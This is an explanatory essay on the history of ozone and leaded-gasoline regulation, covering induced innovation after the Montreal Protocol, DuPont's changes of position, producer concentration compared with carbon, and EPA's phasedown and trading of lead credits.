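To test whether the treaty prompted this research, Dugoua listed 14 substitute molecules. Twelve came from an industry-backed study of possible replacements, published in 1988, and two from histories of the treaty. She then searched for every known name of each molecule in 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned any of the molecules, and the number was flat, but it then rose sharply. Patents that mention HFC-134a, for example, went from about one a year to about thirty.

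A rise after 1987 could also reflect general growth in chemical research. To account for this, Dugoua used for comparison chemicals that the treaty did not affect, chosen from a list of hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde. They have similar industrial uses but no connection to the ozone layer. US law began to regulate them in the 1990s, so she stopped counting patents in 1992 and articles in 1995.

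Her main method, difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before)

The subtraction removes whatever raised the counts for both groups. It gives the right answer only if the two counts would have moved in parallel without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Dugoua chose the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. She also adjusted for differences in subject matter, which she measured with software that sorts documents by their words.

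On this estimate, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. It also appeared in about 13 more articles a year, from a base of 2.2. She gives this increase as 576 percent in her results and rounds it to 500 percent in her introduction.

This method treats each molecule as a separate case, although nearly 40 percent of the patents mention more than one of them. Dugoua's alternative, the synthetic control method, avoids the problem by treating all 14 molecules as one and counting each document once. It weights the document counts for thirty pollutants so that their average follows the count for the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985. After that, the same weighted average estimates what the count would have been without the treaty, and the gap between this estimate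 and the real count is the treaty's effect. It came to 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135 percent and 180 percent. As a check, she repeated the calculation for each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it, and most of the resulting effects were smaller than the one for the substitutes.

The synthetic control estimates are safer to quote because they do not count the same patent several times. Even by these estimates, research more than doubled. A journal version, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* with the same conclusions.

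### Hidden inventions and other explanations

Monthly patent applications for the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987, and most of those from DuPont and Allied-Signal, the two most active firms, came after 1989. Dugoua argues that if firms had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them worth selling, they would have hurried to patent them as soon as it was signed, before a competitor could. Of the 566 firms that took out patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before.

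The test does not rule out some work on substitutes before the treaty. DuPont and Allied-Signal had probably done some, because each applied within weeks of the signing for patents that later inventors cited heavily. But these few early patents fell far short of a complete set of substitutes.

Dugoua also considers whether alarmed consumers, rather than the treaty, drove the research. She identifies six substitutes used only in applications that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply, so consumer pressure is unlikely to have been the main cause.

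The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the science. In March 1988, six months after the signing, scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. This discovery made strict regulation more likely with or without a treaty. Comparing the substitutes with benzene cannot remove its effect, because it had no bearing on benzene. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of later amendments to the treaty and the national laws that implemented it. Her results are strong evidence that the prospect of binding limits caused the research, but weaker evidence that the 1987 text alone did.

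Patent counts measure effort better than success, and a patent that mentions a substitute may have little to do with replacing CFCs in refrigerators. The most cited patent in her collection, for example, covers an asthma inhaler that uses HFC-134a as its propellant.

A bigger gap is that much of the solution did not involve these molecules. Andersen and colleagues estimate that other fluorine-based chemicals replaced ozone-depleting substances in only about 15 percent of their former uses. For the rest, users found a different technology, contained the chemicals better or gave up the product. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. A count of documents on 14 molecules misses such changes, so it cannot measure how much of the whole phaseout the treaty brought about.

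### How the targets rose

The 1987 treaty required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but it gave developing countries extra time. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that even if every country joined, world use of the two main CFCs would fall by only 15 to 35 percent by 1999. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and added other chemicals to the treaty. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996 and set limits on HCFCs.

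Dugoua uses induced innovation to explain this sequence. In standard models of environmental treaties, including economist Scott Barrett's influential 1994 model, many countries stay in a treaty only when cuts are cheap, and they would make most of those cuts without a treaty. These models usually hold the cost of cutting constant, while Dugoua allows cuts made now to lower the cost of later ones.

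In the earlier example of ten countries, each cut brings every country $3. Suppose the countries first agree on some easier cuts that cost $2 each, and the research this prompts lowers the cost of the harder ones from $10 to $2.50. Each harder cut now costs less than the $3 it brings the country making it, so a treaty that required only cuts that were already worthwhile has made the harder ones worthwhile too.

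Falling costs were only one reason the targets rose. New evidence of damage created the demand for stricter limits, and progress on substitutes made it easier for governments to agree to them. By September 1988, before the patent counts had risen measurably, the head of EPA was calling for a complete phaseout. DuPont had promised in March of that year to stop making CFCs, though its officials said that alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

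### Learning one sector at a time

The treaty required governments to review its targets regularly, so they needed to know what industry could do. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, set up expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels later merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which had separate committees for uses such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and halons. The committees worked out where substitutes could be used, which ones would work and how soon, and governments drew on their reports when they revised the targets.

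Many of the experts came from companies and armed forces that used the chemicals. Such people know the equipment well but may have reasons to exaggerate how hard it is to change. Tolba reduced that risk by favoring people from organizations that had already pledged to phase the chemicals out.

With halons, for example, GAO found in early 1989 that no other fire extinguisher had their useful properties. The committee's leaders, one of whom also ran the US Air Force's halon phaseout, realized that users did not need a perfect replacement. About 90 percent of emissions came from testing equipment and training firefighters, which users could do without halon. Electronics experts showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most computer rooms, and that companies could guard against losing data by storing copies elsewhere. Rich countries stopped producing halons in 1994, two years before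 they stopped producing CFCs. That early end is not in doubt, but this history comes from Andersen and colleagues, and it may give the committees too much credit because Andersen helped lead the one on solvents.

In *Fixing the Climate*, Charles Sabel and David Victor attribute Montreal's success mainly to this kind of learning. As the International Science Council (2022) summarizes their argument, negotiators began with only a "thin" consensus about the danger and put little technical detail in the treaty. Companies and local regulators had to find solutions by trial and error, and regular reviews turned what they learned into new targets. Sabel and Victor think that diplomacy mostly follows such experiments rather than leading them, and that climate negotiators were wrong to seek a global agreement first.

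The history of the committees supports much of this, but the timing of the research does not fit the idea that diplomacy follows it. Chemical companies experimented with substitutes in the 1970s and stopped when regulation looked unlikely. They resumed the work on a large scale only after governments had agreed on binding limits. The committees could speed up the search and report the results to governments, but they began work after the treaty had given companies a reason to search. Since the Montreal Protocol had both binding limits and regular reviews from the start, its history cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

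### How ready a substitute has to be

In 1987, users could buy substitutes for CFCs in sprays and food packaging, but not for most refrigeration, insulation or electronics. Governments agreed to the treaty anyway, so a credible route to a substitute may be enough. By then chemical companies could name the likely molecules, give a rough price and list the remaining tests. DuPont's estimate of about five years proved reasonable, since carmakers were installing HFC-134a by the early 1990s.

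The CFC uses that were easy to replace also mattered, because cutting them let countries meet the first targets while companies worked on the harder uses. A government could not count on the same sequence for a harm with no cheap first cuts or no plausible substitute for its source. Binding limits can speed up a search that chemists already know how to conduct, but the CFC case is not evidence that limits can produce a discovery on schedule.

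The companies tested substitutes mainly for toxicity and effects on ozone, but many HCFCs and HFCs also warm the climate strongly. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too.

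## Few producers or many emitters

A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, while anyone who drives a car or heats a house with gas emits carbon dioxide. Many accounts of the Montreal Protocol treat the small number of producers as an advantage, because regulators can monitor a few companies more easily than millions of households. It can also be a disadvantage, because a few companies can organize against a regulation more easily than millions of households can organize in favor of it.

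### Why a small industry can be harder to regulate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why firms are tempted to free ride on lobbying. Defeating a regulation benefits every firm it would have covered, including those that paid nothing toward the lobbying, which makes lobbying a public good within the industry. A firm will pay for a campaign only if its share of the savings exceeds its contribution.

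Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year and bring 100 million people a benefit of $2 each, and a campaign to stop it would cost $10 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each stands to lose $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If it has 10,000 equal firms, each stands to lose $10,000, and none would pay for it alone. Individual members of the public have the least reason to act. Few will spend an afternoon defending a rule that is worth $2 to them, even though its total benefit of $200 million is twice its cost.

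The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*.

| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| A few benefit | Interest-group politics (antitrust) | Client politics (farm subsidies) |
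| Many benefit | Entrepreneurial politics (clean air) | Majoritarian politics (labor regulation) |

Limits on CFCs, lead and sulfur began as what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, since a few firms would pay and the public would benefit. Such rules usually pass only when a campaigner or official rouses the public, often after an alarming event like the discovery of the ozone hole. Limits on carbon dioxide fit much the same category, although drivers and householders would pay as well as coal and oil companies. Wilson's categories therefore don't explain why CFCs were easier to control. Olson's argument is even a reason to expect the opposite, because the CFC industry was small enough to fight limits effectively.

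### How many parties there were to regulate

The number of regulated parties depends on where one counts along the chain from factory to exhaust pipe. The first three rows describe the United States, and the last describes the world.

| Pollutant | Makers of the substance or fuel | Those who used or emitted it | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Five companies in the 1980s | Thousands of manufacturers and repair shops | Producers and importers |
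| Lead in gasoline | Four makers of the additive in the 1970s | A few hundred refineries and over 100 million vehicles | Refineries |
| Sulfur dioxide | More than 3,000 coal mines in 1990 | 110 power plants in the first phase of the 1990 law | Power plants |
| Carbon dioxide | 32 companies for over half of fossil emissions in 2024 | More than a billion vehicles, plus buildings, factories and power plants | Varies by country |

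Thirteen CFC producers worldwide founded the joint testing programs of the late 1980s, and membership later grew to seventeen, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

The figure of 32 companies comes from the Carbon Majors database, whose latest update appeared in January 2026. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 36 companies accounted for half of the total in 2023. The five largest (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, National Iranian Oil and Gazprom) accounted for 18 percent of fossil emissions in 2024. The five largest investor-owned companies, led by ExxonMobil, accounted for 5.5 percent.

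These totals, from InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database*, include both a producer's own emissions and those from burning the fuel it sells, so most of Aramco's total comes from its customers. The figures identify companies through which a government could control carbon. They do not mean that 32 boards of directors could halve the world's emissions by themselves, because buyers would turn to other suppliers wherever those had fuel to sell.

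Fossil fuel production is concentrated, but much less so than CFC production was. DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, while the five biggest fossil fuel producers together supply a smaller share of the world's fossil fuels.

### Limits on makers and limits on users

A government regulates upstream when it limits a substance where companies make, extract or import it, and downstream when it limits the people who use or emit it. Upstream limits work well when a known fraction of what companies sell ends up in the air. CFCs meet that condition because nearly all of the gas eventually leaks out unless somebody captures and destroys it. The Montreal Protocol therefore limited each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 1988 EPA divided the US allowance among producers and importers according to their business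 in 1986, so it did not have to write a separate rule for every refrigerator factory.

The chemistry of carbon would allow the same approach. Burning a ton of carbon produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so a tax or limit at the mine, the well and the port would cover most of the emissions from all those vehicles and furnaces. The approach suits sulfur less well because a power plant can remove sulfur from its smoke, and a limit at the mine would have given plants no reason to do so. There were also few enough plants to put a meter in each smokestack. For lead, EPA limited the refiners, who decided how much additive went into each gallon of gasoline.

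The large number of people who burn fossil fuel therefore does not seriously hinder enforcement, but it does make limits politically difficult, because an upstream limit makes fuel scarcer and more expensive for everyone who uses it. Even the CFC phaseout faced this problem. DuPont planned to stop production in 1994, but American carmakers had been slow to change their air conditioners, and about 140 million cars still needed CFCs for servicing. The carmakers lobbied, officials feared that voters would resent higher repair bills, and the US government asked DuPont to keep producing for another year.

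### DuPont changes sides

At first, DuPont denied that there was a problem. In 1974 one of its vice presidents told Congress that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a campaigning magazine. The company argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for more research and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

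Some large companies stopped using CFCs in sprays before any national ban. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would do so, and others followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. It also reports that DuPont and other US producers then lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. American factories had too much capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation.

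When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an alliance of producers and users to resist them. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived pressure for regulation. In June 1986 Joe Steed and another DuPont scientist began to recalculate the risk using industry production figures, which showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. They found that continued growth would deplete ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the alliance's director also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

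In September 1986 DuPont called for an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard from emissions at their existing level, but it argued that nobody could say what rate of growth would be safe. It also wrote that only international cooperation would work, partly because controls raised questions of trade and fairness. DuPont now supported a worldwide limit, but it still opposed a phaseout and stricter rules for American firms alone.

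DuPont changed its position again in March 1988, when it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Three weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, its chairman, Richard Heckert, had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Then, the week before the announcement, a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned by as much as 3 percent over some populated parts of the United States and Europe.

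### Imperial Chemical Industries and the European producers

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) came to support limits later than DuPont. European producers suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Before the treaty, they accepted a worldwide limit only if it left room for production to grow. Britain, home of ICI, and France, home of its competitor Atochem, were the producing countries most reluctant to agree to controls.

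Once governments had signed the treaty, the leading producers said they supported it, and ICI was soon racing DuPont to manufacture HFC-134a. By mid-1989 the major producers had committed to an eventual phaseout, although ICI and Atochem still wanted to move more cautiously than the German company Hoechst.

ICI's investments then led it to favor stricter rules on the replacements than DuPont did. DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production while developing HFCs. ICI added no HCFC capacity and urged its customers and the British government to switch early to HFCs. European governments other than France began to press for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States, which had demanded stricter controls in the mid-1980s, defended them. Falkner attributes this near reversal to the companies' different product strategies.

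### What the split changed

Governments never seriously considered running their own research programs to find substitutes, so they depended on chemical companies to tell them how fast a phaseout could go. Falkner calls the influence this gave the companies "technological power". It is greatest when the companies agree. After DuPont endorsed a complete phaseout, other producers could hardly claim it was impossible. Similarly, in Europe, Hoechst adopted a 1995 target in April 1989, and the German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster.

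Users were even less likely to act together. They ranged from one-person repair shops to electronics multinationals, and Falkner considers them too diverse to have coordinated their response. Electronics companies had no close ties to the chemical industry and soon found other ways to clean circuit boards. World use of their main CFC solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. The refrigerator makers' use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

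Falkner claims that company decisions did more than science or politics to make a full phaseout thinkable. It's hard to separate these influences in DuPont's case, because its decision came days after the NASA panel's report. But he points out that the panel did not prove that CFCs were responsible or recommend a policy, and that most user industries kept defending the 50 percent cut after reading the same report. DuPont therefore still had a choice, and its choice mattered more than a small producer's would have.

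### Why DuPont did it

CFCs brought in about $600 million a year for DuPont, but that was only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, and profit margins were below average. At Hoechst the share was 0.5 percent. Low profits help explain why the companies could afford to give up CFCs. They do not explain the timing, because the business had been doing poorly since the 1970s.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the expected sales of substitutes. They report that the substitutes were projected to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and DuPont could expect less competition because the substitutes were harder to make. Users could afford the higher price but would not pay it while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

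This motive was probably real, but DuPont did not behave like a company in a hurry to collect. Its officials wanted a transition of twenty to thirty years when EPA wanted ten, and its chairman was still resisting a phaseout in early March 1988. The new market was also less secure than the simple version of the story suggests. European aerosol makers passed over HCFCs for cheaper hydrocarbons. By 1996, 90 percent of the German household refrigeration market used hydrocarbons too, after a Greenpeace campaign, to the cost of Hoechst's plans for HFCs. (A popular variant holds that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were running out. The original patents dated from around 1930 and had expired decades earlier, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision.)

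Fear of American regulation better explains DuPont's 1986 decision to support an international limit. The company had already lost sales to European competitors under one national ban and expected another. An international limit would also restrict those competitors.

Liability is the most speculative of the proposed motives. A patient with skin cancer could not have shown whose CFCs had caused it, so lawsuits would have been difficult, although a company that kept selling after accepting the evidence would have been easier to sue. Concern about reputation has more support. Hoechst's managers did not want more bad publicity over such a small business. DuPont had publicly promised to stop if the science turned against CFCs, and in March 1988 its own scientists thought it had. Neither the profits from CFCs nor the outlook for substitutes changed much during those three weeks, so the new evidence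 and the old promise best explain the reversal. A company that earned half its revenue from CFCs might have found reasons to doubt the report.

The producers' conduct over HCFCs supports that suspicion. They had invested heavily in these replacements for CFCs and argued that an early ban would discourage investment and prolong CFC use. In 1990 governments set only a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. In 1992 they adopted binding limits, but American companies and their allies won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. Many of the companies that had accepted a rapid end to CFCs thus used their influence to delay the end of HCFCs.

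### When the main asset is at stake

Colgan and colleagues explain a company's or country's position on climate policy by the assets it holds. Oil fields, coal mines and cattle farms are "climate-forcing" assets, which lose value when governments cut emissions, while coastal property and fisheries are "climate-vulnerable" assets, which lose value when governments don't. The owners of each try to protect them, and because wealth brings political influence, a victory for one side makes its next victory easier.

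Colgan and colleagues call a conflict existential when an owner could lose an asset completely and the asset is central to that owner. DuPont stood to lose its CFC business completely, but CFCs made up only 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont could also use its chemists and customer relationships to sell HFCs, whereas an oil field produces only oil and gas. For Saudi Arabia or a coal company, deep cuts in carbon emissions would meet both conditions. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that $4 trillion of fossil fuel assets could become worthless if countries hold warming to 2°C.

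This theory also corrects the model of free riding. In the earlier example of ten countries, each country gained $3 from every cut made elsewhere, so even a country that refused to cut benefited when others did. But an oil exporter can lose when other countries cut, because they buy less of its oil. Colgan and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine a UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have no reason to do that, since it would gain from other countries' cuts.

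State ownership makes such opposition stronger. Governments wholly or mostly owned all ten of the largest corporate emitters in 2024, according to Carbon Pulse's *32 companies linked to over half of global fossil fuel and cement* (2026). These companies hardly need to lobby at home, because their owner also makes the rules and sends the negotiators to climate talks. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but countries that produce fossil fuels blocked it. Inside Climate News reports that countries opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest corporate emitters.

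In their article, Colgan and colleagues illustrate their model with examples but do not test it statistically, and they acknowledge exceptions. Norway is rich in oil yet relatively favorable to climate policy, partly because it has moved much of its oil wealth into a fund that can invest elsewhere. Green (2023), in *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement*, describes carmakers and electric utilities as "convertible" because they can sell low-carbon versions of the same product. But the owners of clean assets are still politically weak. She cites a study in which trade associations opposed to climate policy outspent renewable energy associations by 14 to 1.

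### When concentration helps

Any limit is cheaper to enforce when production is concentrated in a few companies. Concentration also helps a government adopt the limit if at least one large producer expects to stay in business afterward, because that company can break with the rest of the industry and show that compliance is possible. It makes adoption harder if every large producer would lose its main source of income, because the producers then have both the means and a strong motive to resist together.

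A company that breaks with its industry must have something else to sell if the split is to lead to regulation. BP and Shell left the main American business group opposing climate limits in the late 1990s, a split like DuPont's in 1986. But both companies still earned their money from oil and gas, and their departure did not bring binding limits on American emissions.

Concentrated producers can lose even when they stay united, as the American makers of tetraethyl lead did. All four, including DuPont, sued to overturn EPA's limits on lead in gasoline, and the courts ruled against them in 1976. By then they also faced carmakers, a much larger industry that needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters.

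## Catalytic converters and the end of leaded gasoline

American carmakers turned against lead because of a law aimed at other pollutants. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by model year 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by model year 1976. To meet those limits, the carmakers chose the catalytic converter, which uses a metal catalyst to turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead disables the catalyst, so cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline. As these cars replaced older ones, the market for leaded gasoline shrank each year.

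### How lead disables a converter

Inside a converter, hot exhaust flows over ceramic coated with platinum or similar metals. Gas molecules cling to the metal, which loosens the bonds inside them and lets them react at temperatures where they would otherwise pass through unchanged:

- Carbon monoxide: 2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂
- Hydrocarbons, such as octane: 2C₈H₁₈ + 25O₂ → 16CO₂ + 18H₂O
- Nitric oxide: 2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

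The converters of 1975 controlled only carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Nearly all American cars built after 1981 had "three-way" converters, which also controlled nitrogen oxides.

These reactions do not consume the metal, but they happen only where the gas can reach its surface, and leaded exhaust covers that surface with deposits. The EPA study *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reports that lead poisoning of a three-way converter raised a car's emissions of hydrocarbons by 500 percent, carbon monoxide by 300 percent and nitrogen oxides by 100 percent.

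The catalytic converter does not help limit climate change, because it turns other pollutants into carbon dioxide. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* notes that it may have slightly increased carbon dioxide emissions.

### Carmakers against lead producers

General Motors introduced leaded gasoline in the 1920s, but in February 1970 its president, Edward Cole, told Business Week (1970) that GM knew of no way to meet strict limits on exhaust particles with lead in the fuel. UPI's *GM chief thinks Detroit can eliminate pollution* (1970) reported that in April he promised converters by 1974. GM was therefore already preparing for stricter limits before Congress set a deadline in the Clean Air Act amendments that December.

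Most oil refiners and the makers of the lead additive objected. A newspaper report from October 1970, *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America*, gives the refiners' estimate of the cost of conversion as $2 billion to $5 billion. The chairman of the Ethyl Corporation argued that unleaded gasoline would add to pollution because of the other ingredients it needed. Yet eight large oil companies were selling an unleaded grade by August 1971.

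Carmakers also disliked the exhaust limits and asked for more time. In 1973 EPA replaced the 1975 limits with looser ones, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. EPA thought most cars sold outside California could meet the new limits without a converter. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, told a Senate subcommittee that he had hoped to use converters only in California but would need them on about 15 percent of Ford's other cars. GM expected to put them on most of its cars and perhaps all, partly because converters let it tune engines for better performance and fuel economy. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine that needed no converter and could run on leaded fuel. The law set a limit on exhaust, and most companies found the converter the best way to meet it, so accounts that call the converter mandatory from 1975 are slightly inaccurate.

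Once carmakers had chosen catalytic converters, they had a commercial reason to want lead out of gasoline. EPA had to decide how much lead "unleaded" gasoline could contain, because tanks and pipes that had carried leaded fuel would contaminate it. Most carmakers asked for a maximum of 0.03 grams per gallon, the oil industry asked for 0.07, and EPA chose 0.05.

### The unleaded pump

Drivers would not buy cars that few stations could refuel, and stations would not install new pumps for cars that nobody yet owned. EPA dealt with this in January 1973 by ordering every station that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer an unleaded grade from July 1974, just before the 1975 models went on sale. It also limited the filler opening on converter cars to 0.91 inches and required the spouts on leaded pumps to be at least 0.93 inches wide, so that leaded spouts would not fit.

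Oil companies sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld almost all of the rule in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974). The judges found that refining gasoline without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive". The harder part was cleaning or replacing equipment that years of leaded fuel had contaminated.

EPA won this case without having to show that lead from cars had harmed anyone. The Clean Air Act let it restrict a fuel additive if its emissions would either endanger public health or significantly impair an emission control device. The additive makers had contested lead's effects on health for fifty years, but nobody seriously disputed that it ruined converters.

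### How new cars shrank the market for lead

This example uses a fleet of 100 million cars that all burn the same amount of fuel. Each year drivers replace the ten million oldest with cars that have converters. In the last column, 15 percent of the converter cars run on leaded fuel anyway.

| Years since the first converter cars | Cars with converters | Cars on leaded fuel if everyone obeys | Cars on leaded fuel if 15% of converter cars misuse it |
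|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 90 million | 91.5 million |
| 5 | 50 million | 50 million | 57.5 million |
| 10 | 100 million | 0 | 15 million |

The real market started out much like the example. In 1976 about 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead, even though most new cars had converters. The shift to unleaded fuel was then slower than in the example, because many cars last longer than ten years. Leaded fuel still made up some 45 percent of sales in 1985, according to TIME's *Putting the Knock on Lead*.

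An EPA survey in 1983 found leaded fuel in about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that required unleaded, despite their narrow filler openings. Leaded gasoline cost drivers about 7 cents a gallon less than unleaded, although the difference in refining cost was under 2 cents. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that, without a new rule, leaded fuel would never fall below 20 percent of the gasoline Americans used, even as new cars replaced old ones.

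### The health rule and the Ethyl case

In November 1973, under a court order to decide, EPA issued a separate rule limiting lead in gasoline to protect health. The limit applied to the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. EPA (1973) announced a limit of 1.7 grams per gallon for 1975, falling to 0.6 grams by 1978, and estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

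This time EPA had to defend its view of the medical evidence. The additive makers and a refiners' association argued that the law required proof of actual harm, and that lead from gasoline caused it by itself. People also take in lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. In December 1974 a three-judge panel agreed with the companies and set the rule aside by two to one.

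In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reinstated the health rule by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, so a law against endangerment lets an agency act before the harm has happened. A "significant risk of harm" was enough, and EPA could count lead from gasoline as an addition to lead from other sources. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the health rule would have fallen, but gas stations would still have had unleaded pumps.

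Even after winning, EPA postponed the first limits until October 1979, and averaging let refiners keep using lead. Under a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon averaged over all gasoline, a refinery that made half its gasoline unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that made three-quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. Drivers' switch to unleaded fuel therefore did not lower the total amount of lead the rule allowed.

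EPA closed this gap in 1982 by applying a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to leaded gasoline alone. It had come close to relaxing the limits instead, as a Reagan administration task force on regulatory relief and almost the whole refining industry wanted. Then the Centers for Disease Control released new evidence that lead harmed health, and several large refiners changed their minds. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) explains that these companies had already paid for equipment to replace lead, so strict limits without exemptions for small refineries would now hurt their competitors more than them. DuPont reasoned similarly when it backed international limits on CFCs.

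### The 1985 decision

In March 1985 EPA announced that the limit on lead in leaded gasoline would fall from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July and to 0.1 in January 1986, a cut of about 90 percent in six months. It did so partly because drivers were switching to unleaded gasoline more slowly than it had expected. According to EPA (1985), refiners were on course to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988, two-thirds more than the agency had projected in 1982.

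Schwartz and colleagues estimated what the new limit would do in 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| Effect in 1986 | Value |
|---|---|
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | $5,897 million |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | $914 million |
| Less medical care and remedial schooling for children | $600 million |
| Less of the other exhaust pollutants | $222 million |
| Better fuel economy | $187 million |
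| Extra cost of refining | −$608 million |

The benefits come to almost 13 times the cost, but three-quarters of them depend on a link between lead and blood pressure that two studies had only just reported. Because the evidence was so new, EPA did not rely on that link. Without the blood pressure benefits, the rest still come to about three times the cost.

The figure for children is deliberately low. It includes $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whose blood lead would otherwise have exceeded the level at which doctors recommended follow-up, but excludes lasting mental damage and any benefit to children below that level.

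Savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the added cost of refining gasoline without lead, because lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. Even many of the people who bought leaded gasoline therefore lost money on it. They saw the lower pump price every week, but the repair bills came much later, and they may not have connected them with the fuel.

EPA stopped short of a ban because it feared that some older engines, especially in farm machinery, needed a little lead to protect their valves. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that EPA put the necessary amount at 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon. The ban for road vehicles came in 1996, when very little leaded gasoline remained.

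### How refiners traded and banked lead

A refinery that stops using lead has to raise octane another way. Large refineries often had equipment that could rearrange gasoline molecules into forms that resist knock, but many small ones did not. From November 1982, EPA let refineries meet the lead limit jointly, an approach similar to the allowance trading it later used for sulfur.

If two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows each to use 110 million grams of lead. If one uses only 80 million, it can sell the right to use the other 30 million to the second, which can then use 140 million. Together they still average 1.1 grams per gallon. Newell and Rogers report early prices of under a cent per gram, so the buyer would pay less than $300,000, and would buy only if replacing the lead cost more.

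Banking extended the same idea over time. Refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could bank the difference for use in 1986 and 1987, when the limit was much harder to meet. EPA had expected them to bank up to 9.1 billion grams of lead, cutting the cost of the new limit by as much as $226 million, or about 20 percent. They banked 10.6 billion grams, so the savings were probably larger than EPA had estimated.

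There is good evidence that trading cut costs, but the amount saved is uncertain. Newell and Rogers put the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars, but EPA never collected prices systematically, so the estimate relies on anecdotal ones. The volume of trade is better established. It grew from about 7 percent of all lead used in 1983 to more than half in 1987, and refiners would have had little reason to trade that much if they were not saving money. The need to find a partner, agree on a price and reveal business information discouraged some deals, but Newell and Rogers cite a statistical estimate that these transaction costs used up only about a tenth of the possible gains.

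The system was also easy to cheat. Because the limit applied to lead per gallon, a service station could dilute leaded gasoline with alcohol, report a lower average and sell the unused lead allowance as credits. About 600 such blenders had joined by early 1986, alongside some 250 refineries, and their reports were full of errors. False credits could be traded several times before EPA noticed. After the agency began auditing suspect firms, it proposed $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

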